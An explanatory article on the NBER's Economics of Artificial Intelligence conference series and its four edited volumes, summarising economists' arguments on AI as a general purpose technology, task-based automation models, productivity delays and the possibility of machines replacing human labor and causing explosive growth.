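# The NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conferences and Their Volumes

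## The conferences and their volumes, 2017 to 2026

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private, non-profit research organization in the United States, founded in 1920. Most of its affiliated economists teach at universities, and they use the NBER to circulate working papers and to meet. Since 2017 the NBER has run a yearly conference on the economics of artificial intelligence (AI). Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, professors at the University of Toronto, began the series, which has produced four edited volumes so far.

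Two views of AI appear throughout those volumes. In one, AI is a technology like the steam engine or the computer. It is useful almost everywhere, but its benefits arrive slowly, and it creates new kinds of work as well as threatening old ones. In the other, AI eventually does nearly all the work that people are now paid to do, and the lessons of earlier technologies no longer apply. Several economists have written on both sides, sometimes only a few years apart, so the two views don't correspond to two separate groups of economists.

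The organizers of an NBER conference volume invite the papers and assign each one a discussant, whose comment may appear in print after the chapter. Authors may not recommend policies. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) reprint this rule at the front of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the first book of the series. Before publication, the NBER's president sends every member of its board a notice with an abstract and a table of contents. Publication must then wait 45 days, during which any director can object that the manuscript contains a policy recommendation. If the author disputes the objection, a committee of the board decides. Discussants from outside the NBER are exempt. Authors therefore work out what a tax or a regulation would do without urging anyone to adopt it, though the distinction can be hard to draw. For example, Jason Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council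 of Economic Advisers, wrote in his 2019 chapter, "We need more artificial intelligence."

### Toronto, September 2017

The first conference took place in Toronto on September 13–14, 2017. The White House had published several reports on AI and the economy the year before, but economists had done little research on the subject, and what existed drew on older technologies such as factory robots. In their *Introduction* to the first volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb quote their invitation to the conference. They asked guests to think back to 1995, when the internet was about to change whole industries, and to imagine how research on it would have gone if the leading economists had met then to plan it. They thought economists still had that chance with AI, and they wanted 30 of them to lay out a research agenda for the next 20 years.

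The guests did not have to bring finished research, and the organizers encouraged speculation. Each guest wrote about AI from the field of economics they knew best. As a result, the chapters vary widely in length. Tyler Cowen's list of neglected questions takes up five pages, while the model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo takes up forty. Manuel Trajtenberg's chapter began as a discussion of a paper by the historian Joel Mokyr that was published elsewhere.

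Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Russ Salakhutdinov, all prominent in the development of modern machine learning, also attended. They told the economists what the technology could do and how they expected it to develop. Patrick Francois, a discussant, said he found the scientists "compelling" on the possibility that machines would eventually do everything at least as well as humans.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a philanthropy that supports research in science and economics, funded the conference together with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up program at the University of Toronto. The NBER already had an initiative on the economics of digitization under Shane Greenstein, and it backed the conference early. The Sloan Foundation helped launch the digitization group in 2010 and the AI group in 2017. According to the foundation (2023),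 only "scattered researchers" worked on either subject when the groups began.

### The later meetings

Catherine Tucker of MIT had joined the three founders as an organizer by the meeting of September 26–27, 2019, according to vLex's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. The NBER's list of participants that year included Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the labor economist David Autor. The four organizers held a workshop for young scholars at Toronto's business school the day before the meeting, as the NBER records, and another took place online in September 2020. The workshops met a practical need, because few economics departments employed anyone who could supervise a thesis on AI. According to the Sloan Foundation, hundreds of junior faculty received training and mentoring through the AI and digitization groups.

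The pandemic moved the 2020 conference to Zoom. The papers the NBER lists for it are fairly representative of the subject before chatbots. They covered hiring, algorithmic advice for health insurance customers, and companies that word their disclosures for machine readers. Two others, on the long-run share of labor and on steering technological progress, dealt with questions that became prominent again five years later.

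In 2023 the Sloan Foundation gave $974,520 to merge the AI and digitization groups. The foundation explained that research on the two subjects was converging and that it could not fund both communities indefinitely. Tucker and Goldfarb lead the combined program, which the NBER now calls "Economics of AI and Digitization".

That year's conference, on September 22, was the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT and made generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) familiar to the public. The NBER's program lists Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which both sell such systems, as funders alongside Sloan. The papers changed more gradually than the technology. One weighed economic growth against the risk of human extinction from AI. Another studied the house-price estimates of the property website Zillow, which use an older kind of machine learning. The 2024 meeting, on political economy,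 included speakers on who owns the writing and pictures that generative AI is trained on.

The 2025 meeting, held at Stanford University on September 18–19, broke with the pattern. Agrawal was the only founder among the organizers, joined by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* reproduces Brynjolfsson's opening instructions to the speakers. He asked them to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI exists, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work and so changes the whole economy. He illustrated this with the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center", from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The editors explain the phrase as millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds in virtually every field, each working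 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The speakers had to say what would follow in their own area. They were not asked to address whether or when such systems will arrive, both of which the editors call uncertain.

The NBER called this meeting a "workshop", but it was almost certainly the ninth conference in the numbered series. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, in their *Introduction* to the political economy volume, count the September 2024 conference as the eighth, and the call for papers in NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* lists the September 2026 conference as the tenth. NBER's *Conferences and Meetings, Fall-Winter 2025* contains no other candidate for the ninth.

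The tenth conference was back in Toronto, on September 23–24, 2026, with Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb and Tucker again as the organizers. They chose AI in China as the theme and asked for papers on how Chinese firms and agencies create, use and regulate it, and how that compares with the rest of the world. The call also invited work on trade, national security, inequality and the labor market. By then NBER was also holding AI events outside this series. Its *Conferences and Meetings, Summer 2026* lists separate events on AI and economic measurement, AI in health care, and AI and financial markets, all within six weeks of each other.

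### The four volumes

Most of the meetings produced no book. Authors submitted completed papers, which economists usually publish in journals. The volumes come from meetings for which the organizers commissioned work to set an agenda.

| Volume | Year | Editors | Conference | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* | 2019 | Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb | Toronto, September 13–14, 2017 | Productivity, growth, jobs, regulation, and economics itself as a discipline |
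| *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Health Care Challenges* | 2024 | Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb, Tucker | Second day of the conference of September 22–23, 2022 | Why medicine has been slow to adopt AI |
| *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* | 2026 | Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb, Tucker | Toronto, September 2024 | Regulation, military power, political identity |
| *The Economics of Transformative AI* | 2026 | Agrawal, Brynjolfsson, Korinek | Stanford, September 18–19, 2025 | An economy with AI at or above human level |

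The first volume is by far the broadest, with 24 chapters and seven printed comments. The last volume has sixteen studies and is dated September 4, 2026. Its editors had already outlined a wider research program in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), with nine "Grand Challenges" that include growth, income distribution, safety risks and human well-being.

### What "AI" means, and four terms

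People at the 2017 conference used the term AI for at least three things, which Agrawal and colleagues distinguish. The first is machine learning, a branch of computational statistics and the subject of most of the 2019 chapters. The editors describe it as prediction, meaning the use of information one has to fill in information one lacks. The second is artificial general intelligence, a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence in all areas. The third is automation, which the editors regard as a possible consequence of AI rather than AI itself.

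It is easy to confuse one meaning with another, and the evidence available in 2019 made it easier. AI had not yet spread widely, so researchers studying its effects often used data on factory robots. The effects of a robot that welds car doors may or may not be a good guide to those of a program that drafts contracts.

The editors wrote that machines smarter than people would have "extraordinary" economic effects, which deserved study whether such machines came soon, in a thousand years or never. But they noted that these machines were "not a focal aspect of any chapter". A few authors touched on them, and in the book's closing comment Daniel Kahneman saw little that computers would not eventually do. Six years later, the Stanford organizers made such machines the only assigned topic.

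Four terms recur in nearly everything that follows.

A general purpose technology is one that most sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions by the people who adopt it. Electricity is the usual example. Electric motors saved energy, but most of the productivity gain came from engineers being able to design and locate factories differently.

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings and software.

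In a task model, output comes from many separate tasks, each done by labor or capital, and automation moves tasks from labor to capital. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, people do 60 of them, and each task earns an equal share of income. Labor's share of income is then 60 percent. If machines take over five of those tasks, it falls to 55 percent, but workers do not necessarily earn less. If automation also raises total income from 100 to 110, labor's income rises from 60 to 60.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who brought this framework to the 2017 conference, add that the economy also invents new tasks, which people may do better than machines. The labor share then depends on how quickly these new tasks appear relative to the pace of automation.

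The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Much of the disagreement over how AI will affect growth and wages stems from disagreement about its value. Suppose a product requires two equally weighted tasks, and one becomes a thousand times as productive while the other stays the same. Under the formula economists normally use, output rises about 266-fold if the elasticity is two and about 32-fold if it is one. If the elasticity is one half, output never quite doubles, however productive the first task becomes. One is the dividing line because below it the second task becomes a weak link, meaning that it is essential and hard to improve, and so limits total output.

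### Data, law and trade in the 2019 volume

Much of the first volume covers topics other than the end of work. The third part, for example, covers how machine learning affects markets and the law, and most of its chapters start from data.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that data has diminishing returns. The accuracy of a prediction grows with the square root of the number of observations, so a firm needs four times its rival's data to predict about twice as precisely, and sixteen times to predict about four times as precisely. He also objected to talk of "data network effects", in which a firm with more customers collects more data, improves its product and so pulls further ahead. He called this ordinary learning by doing, which happens only if the firm has people who can analyze the data. His argument favors Google, which has a great deal of data, but the statistics behind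 it are standard.

Goldfarb and Daniel Trefler took the feedback loop more seriously. If it produces large economies of scale, a country whose firms get ahead could earn lasting extra profits, and its government might gain by favoring them with trade policy. The policy works only if the data and know-how stay largely inside the country, because otherwise foreigners share the benefit. They had in mind China, whose share of participants at one major AI research conference rose from 10 percent in 2012 to 24 percent in 2017.

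Tucker gave three reasons why privacy is harder to protect with machine learning than before. Storage is cheap, so data can be kept longer than the person who created it intended. One firm's use of data does not use it up, so others can use it for purposes nobody foresaw. Data about one person also often reveals something about others, which is a problem for any law based on individual consent. For example, someone who has their genome sequenced partly discloses the genomes of their siblings, who never agreed to it.

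Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo analyzed liability for accidents by considering who can prevent the harm. As machines become more autonomous, their users can do less to avoid accidents, so they expected more of the liability to shift to producers. During the transition, though, many machines still need human supervision, and producers cannot watch every user. Some liability therefore has to stay with users, or they will have no reason to train and pay attention.

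### How economists would use machine learning

The final part of the 2019 book is about economists' own tools. Susan Athey expected machine learning to change the field quickly. Economists mostly want to identify causes, such as whether a training program raised wages or more ambitious people signed up for it. Machine learning adds little to this problem, called identification, because even infinite data would not solve it without another source of information, such as an experiment. It helps a great deal with estimation, for example when a dataset has many variables relative to the number of people in it and the researcher would otherwise choose by hand which ones to include. Mara Lederman, commenting on the chapter, pointed out that algorithms increasingly produce the behavior economists study, and that they may not decide in the way economists' models assume people do.

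Paul Milgrom and Steven Tadelis wrote about market design, the branch of economics used to build auctions and marketplaces. They argued that markets often work badly because someone has to guess. The operator of an electricity market must forecast supply and demand, and an online marketplace must guess which of a million listings a buyer wants to see. Better prediction improves the market without changing what people want or own.

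Colin Camerer proposed that behavioral economics could be defined as being open-minded about which variables predict people's choices. A researcher can then include variables such as mood, wording or the time of day, and use an algorithm to find which ones predict choices. He said firms could use the results as a "bionic patch" for human weaknesses or as "malware" that exploits them.

Manav Raj and Robert Seamans complained that, as of 2019, no public dataset showed who was using AI, either at the firm level or across the whole economy. This lack of data holds back much of the rest of the agenda.

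### Health care and politics

The two narrower volumes apply the same tools to particular cases. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues (2024) note in their *Introduction to "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Health Care Challenges"* that medicine has lagged other industries in adopting AI despite thousands of papers on how to use it. Nikhil Sahni and three co-authors estimate that AI could cut US health spending by 5 to 10 percent, or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

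David Dranove and Craig Garthwaite blame incentives. Software that diagnoses well would let hospitals hand much of a physician's work to cheaper staff. But physicians make most of the decisions in a hospital, so a hospital needs their support to adopt software that threatens their work. Sahni and his co-authors think the problem is management rather than how physicians are paid. The most useful evidence comes from Mark Sendak and two colleagues, who had developed and introduced more than 15 AI tools at Duke University's health system. They report that most uses of AI by health systems generate no financial value, especially where insurers pay a fee for each service. That supports an explanation from incentives, though the incentives are the hospital's rather than the physicians', because a hospital that improves care with AI may have no way to get paid for it.

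The other chapters point to scarce clinical data and unsettled regulation. Frustrated by the lack of data, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer set up two organizations, one non-profit and one commercial, that give researchers and developers access to medical records.

The political economy volume brought in political scientists and a military expert. In it, Martin Beraja and Noam Yuchtman argue that AI will cause disputes over property that nobody previously needed to own. For example, existing copyright policy doesn't make clear whether AI companies may train on text and images from the web. Delivery drones need the air above city streets, and somebody has to decide who owns it. How governments settle these claims will affect who profits from AI, perhaps as much as the technology does. Beraja and Yuchtman compared data to oil, and Chiara Farronato replied that the comparison is limited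 because rights over information are much harder to define than rights over oil.

Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius model elections in which feeds curated by AI push voters apart, targeted advertising works best on naive voters, and parties respond with more extreme policies. In their models, competition between platforms does not solve this, but rules that require more varied feeds or weaken targeting could reduce it. At the conference, the political scientist Joshua Tucker pointed out that it is unclear who would lobby for such rules.

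## The view that AI is a general purpose technology like earlier ones

Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity much, and each destroyed some jobs while creating others. If AI is a general purpose technology like them, economists can expect roughly the same from it. Agrawal and colleagues found the comparison natural because human intelligence is itself a general purpose tool.

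### Cheap prediction and the value of judgment

In *Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book for managers, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argued that machine learning makes prediction cheap, just as computers made arithmetic cheap. When arithmetic became cheap, people used more of it where they already needed it, as in accounting, and they also turned other problems into arithmetic, including photography, which had relied on chemistry. In the same way, they argued, cheap prediction leads people to turn new problems into prediction. Driving, for example, becomes a problem of predicting what a good human driver would do. When something gets cheaper, people buy less of its substitutes and more of its complements. Here the substitute is human prediction, and the main complement is judgment.

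*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019) defines prediction and judgment using a model in which a decision maker chooses an action without knowing the state of the world, and the payoff depends on both the action and the state. Prediction supplies information about the state. Judgment is working out what each action would be worth in each state. Economists' models usually leave judgment out because they assume that people already know their payoffs. This is unrealistic. When a bank decides whether to approve a credit card payment, for example, software can estimate the chance of fraud, but someone still has to work out how much the bank loses by turning away an honest customer compared with approving a fraudulent payment.

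A calculation shows how the two work together. Suppose a company could launch a product that earns 10 if demand is strong and loses 20 if it is weak, and the chance of strong demand is 60 percent. Launching is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Not launching is worth 0, so the company doesn't launch. Now suppose the company gets a prediction that is right 90 percent of the time, whether demand is strong or weak, and launches only when the prediction is favorable. It launches into strong demand in 54 percent of cases and into weak demand in 4 percent. Its average payoff is now 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 4.6.

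All of this assumes that the company knows how much it would lose if the launch failed. A manager who wrongly puts that loss at 5 thinks that launching is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, launches without a prediction, and loses 2 on average. The prediction would help this manager, who would hold back after an unfavorable one. But a manager who puts the loss at 1 would think launching worthwhile even after an unfavorable prediction, and so would lose 2 on average with or without it.

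In the example, better prediction leads the company to take a risk it used to avoid. In their 2018 paper *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe this as the way prediction affects measured productivity. They add that outcomes could also become more variable.

Cheaper prediction may not always make judgment more valuable. In the 2019 model, working out a payoff takes time. A prediction saves some of that time because people don't need to think through situations that won't arise, and this makes prediction and judgment complements over a wide middle range of judgment speeds. If judgment is too slow, people stick with the safe choice whatever the prediction, so a better prediction gains them nothing. If judgment is quick enough for people to think through every situation in advance, they gain less from a prediction as their judgment improves. In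 their conclusion, Agrawal and colleagues mention only that judgment must not be too difficult for the two to be complements, but their proof also makes them substitutes when judgment is very easy.

Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that people could keep the decisions of intermediate complexity, whereas many economists assume they will keep the most complex ones. Common situations arise so often that somebody knows the right response and can program it. The rarest situations can't be predicted reliably, so the best policy is a fixed default, which is also easy to program. That leaves people with situations that are fairly uncommon but still predictable. Better AI makes more of the rare situations predictable, which creates work for people, but firms can then study how people decide and program that too.

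Andrea Prat (2019), in his *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, applied the framework to university admissions. A university can train an algorithm on its past students to predict which applicants will get high grades. It cannot learn from those data how much high grades are worth to it, since its reputation and finances depend on what its graduates do over a lifetime. Prat thought cheap prediction should push university leaders to ask that question, and that they would need theory or qualitative research to answer it. He also noted that applicants hire consultants to find out what admissions offices reward. Once a university changes its method, applicants change what they do, and the old data become less useful for predicting grades.

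The argument depends on people supplying the judgment. Agrawal and colleagues assumed they would because AI could not yet work out what people value, except in simple experiments in closed settings. That described the technology of 2017 to 2019, and Kahneman, in the same volume, denied that only people can exercise judgment. If machines can also supply judgment, the need for it is no longer a reason to expect more demand for human work.

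In the 2019 volume's chapter on the technology, Matt Taddy treated machine learning as one component of a full AI system, which breaks a complex problem into many simple prediction tasks. Such a system needs machine learning to carry out the tasks, knowledge of the field to determine how they fit together, and a supply of suitable data. A company that buys prediction software therefore still needs the field knowledge and the data.

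Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote *Power and Prediction* (2022) partly to explain why AI had changed so little since their first book. They argued that most companies were using AI for "point solutions", which replaced one prediction in an existing process and left everything else alone. Large gains require redesigning the whole system, because one better decision often helps only if other people change theirs too. For example, airports have built shops and lounges for passengers who arrive early because they can't predict traffic and security lines. With good enough predictions, passengers wouldn't have to wait, and much of the reason for the airport's design would disappear.

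### Why the gains come late

The need for redesign is also central to the best-known chapter on productivity in the 2019 volume, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson 2019). Between 2010 and 2017, the error rate of the best systems at labeling photos in a standard test fell from over 30 percent to 2.2 percent, compared with about 5 percent for people. Yet US output per hour of work grew by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8 percent of 1995 to 2004. The chapter considers four explanations for slow productivity growth despite such advances in AI.

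The hopes for AI might be false, as they were for flying cars and cheap fusion power. The statistics might miss the benefits of free products such as social networks. The gains might have gone to a few firms, with much of the benefit wasted as rivals fought over it. At the time, two of the most profitable uses of AI were targeting online ads and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. Or the benefits might be real but delayed, because firms need time to install a new technology and reorganize around it.

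They favored delay as the explanation, partly because the evidence for the others was weak. Several studies using different methods had found mismeasurement too small to account for the slowdown, and statistics had surely missed benefits of earlier inventions too. The gap between leading and average firms had widened, but nobody had shown that the resulting waste was large enough to cancel the gains. They could not rule out false hopes, but they showed that slow growth is poor evidence for them. In US data since 1948, growth in output per hour in one decade explains less than 1 percent of the variation in growth in the next. They also estimated what single applications might add. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of drivers needed from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, 120 million private-sector workers could produce what 122 million did before. That would raise productivity by 1.7 percent,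 or 0.17 percent a year over a decade.

Their main evidence was historical. About half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, some thirty years after the shift to the modern form of alternating current began. Most of the gains came from factories redesigned to give each machine its own motor, and these took as many as thirty years to become common. Online shopping also grew slowly, from 0.2 percent of US retail sales in 1999 to just under 10 percent two decades later. Among firms that invested in computers, the productivity benefit peaked after about seven years.

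Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that reorganizing can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Companies spent about $80 billion on self-driving vehicles between 2014 and 2017 and had almost nothing to sell. The engineers' hours counted as labor, but the know-how they built mostly did not count as output, so measured productivity fell below its true level. Later, when such know-how produces goods for sale, the output is counted as a rise in efficiency, which overstates productivity growth. They call this pattern a "J-curve" because the error dips and then rises over time. They therefore still see some mismeasurement as a consequence of investment in AI, but they don't use it to explain the whole slowdown.

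This argument is hard to test because a technology that will pay off late looks the same at first as one that never will, so slow growth can't refute it for many years. The comparison with earlier eras also rests on very few cases. Still, economists kept using the argument after the technology changed. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* (2024) cites the same reasons why generative AI might take time to show up in national statistics despite clear effects inside companies.

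Rebecca Henderson (2019), in her *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"*, was pleased to see economists take organizations seriously. Twenty-five years earlier, she had submitted a paper arguing that old habits hold back established firms, and the journal's editor compared it to a claim that the moon is made of green cheese. But she thought the chapter underestimated the trouble ahead. A strategy chief at one of the world's largest accounting firms had recently told her that the firm planned to hire 75 percent fewer graduates within four to five years, because AI could take over much of its auditing. Helping people through such changes takes time and investment in things like education and relocation. Henderson saw a real risk that without this investment, a public backlash would slow the spread of AI. Trajtenberg also warned that if winners and losers divide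 along party lines, the split may threaten democracy.

### Testing the label

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued from examples that machine learning meets the definition of a general purpose technology. Iain Cockburn, Henderson and Scott Stern looked for systematic evidence in their chapter in the 2019 volume, using a database they built of scientific papers and patents on AI. They found that research using machine learning moved quickly toward applications outside computer science, particularly after 2009. This fits the idea that AI prompts inventions elsewhere, although Matthew Mitchell, their discussant, asked whether AI might instead be an efficient method of imitation.

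In *Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?* (2023), Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used online job postings to try to identify general purpose technologies early, since researchers usually recognize them only in hindsight. Job postings show which skills employers are looking for, and in which industries. A technology that many industries hire for is a better candidate than one that a single sector wants. They compared a set of emerging technologies on this evidence and checked their method against older methods based on patents. They found that machine learning, grouped with related data science tools, was relatively likely to be a general purpose technology. This finding is relative to other new technologies, and it rests on employers' demand before ChatGPT rather than on the benefits they gained. The label had entered official advice by 2025, when the National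 Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* called AI the most promising general purpose technology of the present era.

### Lost tasks and new ones

Workers may or may not share in the gains. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, total pay is total income multiplied by the labor share, so it rises only if income grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. In the earlier example, where automation cut the labor share from 60 to 55 percent, total income has to rise by more than 9.1 percent for workers to earn more.

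Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. A productivity effect works against it, because cheaper production raises incomes and people spend some of the extra income on things that still require labor. The size of this effect depends on how much better or cheaper the machine is than the worker. *Automation and New Tasks*, their 2019 working paper, therefore concludes that workers have less to fear from brilliant technologies than from "so-so technologies". So-so technologies, such as an automated phone line that customers dislike, are just good enough to replace people but save little. If income in the example above rose by only 3 percent, total pay would fall from 60 to about 56.7.

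The productivity effect can raise pay, but only new tasks restore the labor share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. After mechanization in the nineteenth century, new work appeared for machinists, engineers, clerks and managers. If new tasks brought the labor share in the example back up to 58 percent, income would need to grow by only about 3.4 percent for workers to break even.

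The economy may not create enough new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used US industry data to study why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They found that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. They inferred these effects from industry figures rather than observing tasks directly, so the breakdown depends on their model. In their chapter for the 2019 volume, they also warned that workers may lack the skills new tasks require, which would make the adjustment slow and costly even if it eventually succeeds.

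Acemoglu and Restrepo called it a "natural assumption" that people rather than machines get the new tasks, reasoning that new tasks are more complex than old ones. Agrawal and colleagues thought it far from obvious that people have the advantage in complex work, because a machine can follow a fixed default in the most complex situations. In the same volume, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones use a similar framework to model what happens to growth as automation spreads to nearly everything.

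### When automation adds jobs

James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, examines how automation affected individual industries. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and jobs in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand rather than trade. Before these declines, however, textiles, steel and cars had added jobs for many decades while their productivity rose fast. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, and Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold.

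He explains this with the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a new machine doubles what each worker produces and competition cuts the price in half. If the elasticity is two, sales quadruple, and the industry needs twice as many workers. If it is one half, sales rise by only 41 percent, and the industry needs 29 percent fewer workers. Automation adds jobs when the elasticity is above one and removes them when it is below one.

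Bessen argues that the elasticity falls as an industry matures. When cloth is expensive, people buy a first set of clothes and little else, so a price cut brings in many new buyers and uses. Once cloth is cheap, people already have clothes and curtains, and a further price cut raises sales only slightly. A simple model built on this idea reproduces the rise and fall of employment in all three industries reasonably well.

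The usual explanations for the loss of manufacturing jobs fit the history less well. One is that productivity grows faster in manufacturing than in other sectors, but factory employment soared in the nineteenth century even though productivity grew by about 3 percent a year in cotton and steel, faster than in growing corn, oats or wheat. Another is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer, which doesn't explain why demand for cloth grew so quickly at first. The timing also suggests that prices mattered, since consumption took off after specific inventions: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913.

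On this account, AI's effect on employment will differ between industries and will depend on more than how good the technology is. Jobs may grow where people would buy much more of a service if it were cheaper, but only if the industry still needs workers. Bessen's model covers technology that makes workers more productive, and he considers complete replacement rare.

In his chapter of the 2019 volume, Furman asked whether a future that resembles the past should reassure anyone, and his answer was largely no. He saw AI as an opportunity that had not yet had a large effect on the economy or the labor market, and he did not expect it to leave most people without work. He worried about a repeat of recent decades, in which inequality rose and many people stopped working. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one fell from 98 percent in 1954 to about 88 percent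 when he was writing.

The standard argument against mass unemployment is that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job can find one. Furman objected that this adjustment may itself be the problem, because if automation lowers the wages of people with few skills, some of them will give up looking for work. The unemployment rate does not count them, so it can stay low while fewer people work. His concern about low-paid workers was supported by an estimate the Council of Economic Advisers made under his chairmanship, that automation threatened 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, against 4 percent of those paying more than $40. He was also skeptical of a universal basic income, an equal cash payment to everyone, as a remedy, because he thought it would do little to help people back into work.

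## The view that AI could replace human labor altogether

The comparison with steam and electricity holds only if people can always do some valuable work that machines can't. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2019), in his *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, saw no reason to expect that. He was the discussant for Camerer's paper at the 2017 conference, but he spent most of his time on whether anything would remain that only people can do, a question that had come up repeatedly the day before.

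He argued that the brain is a computer made of meat. It is noisy and extremely efficient, "but there is no magic there", so with enough data a machine should eventually be able to do whatever a brain does. He attributed the limits of AI in 2017 to its youth, since deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, had taken off only eight years earlier.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected people to keep the work of judgment. Kahneman called it evaluation and thought machines would do it better, because people are inconsistent and may choose differently when they see the same options twice. He cited a finding about clinicians who predict an outcome in many cases. Researchers fit a simple equation to predict each clinician's answers. The equation then predicts the actual outcome better than the clinician does, because it applies the clinician's own rules of thumb the same way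 every time. Kahneman concluded that a program that observed a person's choices could make better choices for that person.

Researchers could check the clinicians' predictions against what happened, but they have no such check for what a person values. A program that learns from someone's choices still gets its values from that person. The finding therefore supports the case for machines that apply human values consistently, which may be enough to replace many managers, but not for machines that work out for themselves what matters.

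Kahneman also disagreed with LeCun, who had told the conference that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. Kahneman expected robots to read emotions better than people do, and he thought many old people would rather be looked after by a friendly robot than by their own children. Agrawal opened the 2025 meeting by reading from these remarks, which he and his colleagues call "remarkably prescient".

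### Growth when machines do most tasks

The economic effect of such machines depends heavily on whether they take over all tasks or only nearly all. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, studied this with a task model in which the elasticity of substitution is below one, so any task can become a weak link. They chose an elasticity below one because an earlier model by Joseph Zeira, with an elasticity of one, implied that automation should steadily raise both growth and capital's share of income. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

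If the elasticity is one half and nothing else about technology changes, output in their model is

Y = 1 / [β²/K + (1 − β)²/L]

where Y is output, β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labor. The table shows what happens with one unit of labor.

| Share of tasks automated | Output with 1,000 units of capital | Labor share | Highest possible output, with unlimited capital |
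|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 99.9% | 4 |
| 90% | 93 | 93% | 100 |
| 99% | 926 | 9% | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | about 0% | no limit |

When people do half the tasks, output can't exceed 4, however many machines there are. The limit rises to 100 when people do a tenth of the tasks and to 10,000 when they do a hundredth, because the same labor is concentrated on fewer tasks. Labor stops limiting output only when machines do all the tasks.

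With 1,000 units of capital, the worker's pay (output times the labor share) rises from about 4 to 86 as automation goes from 50 to 90 percent. Between 90 and 99 percent, output grows tenfold but pay stays at about 86, so the owners of capital receive the whole gain. At 100 percent, the worker can only do what a unit of capital already does, and pay falls to 1.

If capital grew to 100,000 units while automation stayed at 99 percent, the labor share would recover to 91 percent, because automated goods would become so cheap that people would spend most of their money on the few things that still needed labor. Something similar has happened with farming, which now makes up a tiny part of the economy after machines transformed it.

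Aghion and colleagues describe a race between these two forces. In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero, yet labor still earns about two-thirds of all income. That result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress and not to happen too fast. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't yet know enough about automation to predict which force will be stronger.

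### When machines also do the research

Long-run growth comes from new ideas, so automating research could matter more than automating factories. If machines take over research gradually, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth speeds up without becoming explosive. If machines do all the research, growth can reinforce itself, because new ideas raise output and the extra output funds more machines, which produce more ideas.

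Whether growth then explodes depends on whether a larger stock of ideas makes the next one easier to find. Suppose technology improves by 2 percent a year at first, and its growth rate rises with the square root of its level. After 75 years, technology is 16 times as advanced and growing by 8 percent a year. After 100 years, its level is infinite. If the growth rate doesn't depend on the level, it stays at 2 percent, and if ideas get harder to find, it falls.

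Aghion, Jones and Jones call it a "Type II" growth explosion when output becomes infinite in a finite time. Real output can't be infinite, so the sensible reading is that growth would get extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date. A Type I explosion requires only that machines do every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving.

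With an elasticity of one, even partial automation can cause an explosion, for example when machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. Charles Jones has since marked a step in the proof as wrong in an annotated copy of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. He credits Phil Trammell with a correct proof and links to another, which he calls elegant, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The result stands, but if the elasticity is below one, machines have to do all the tasks to cause an explosion.

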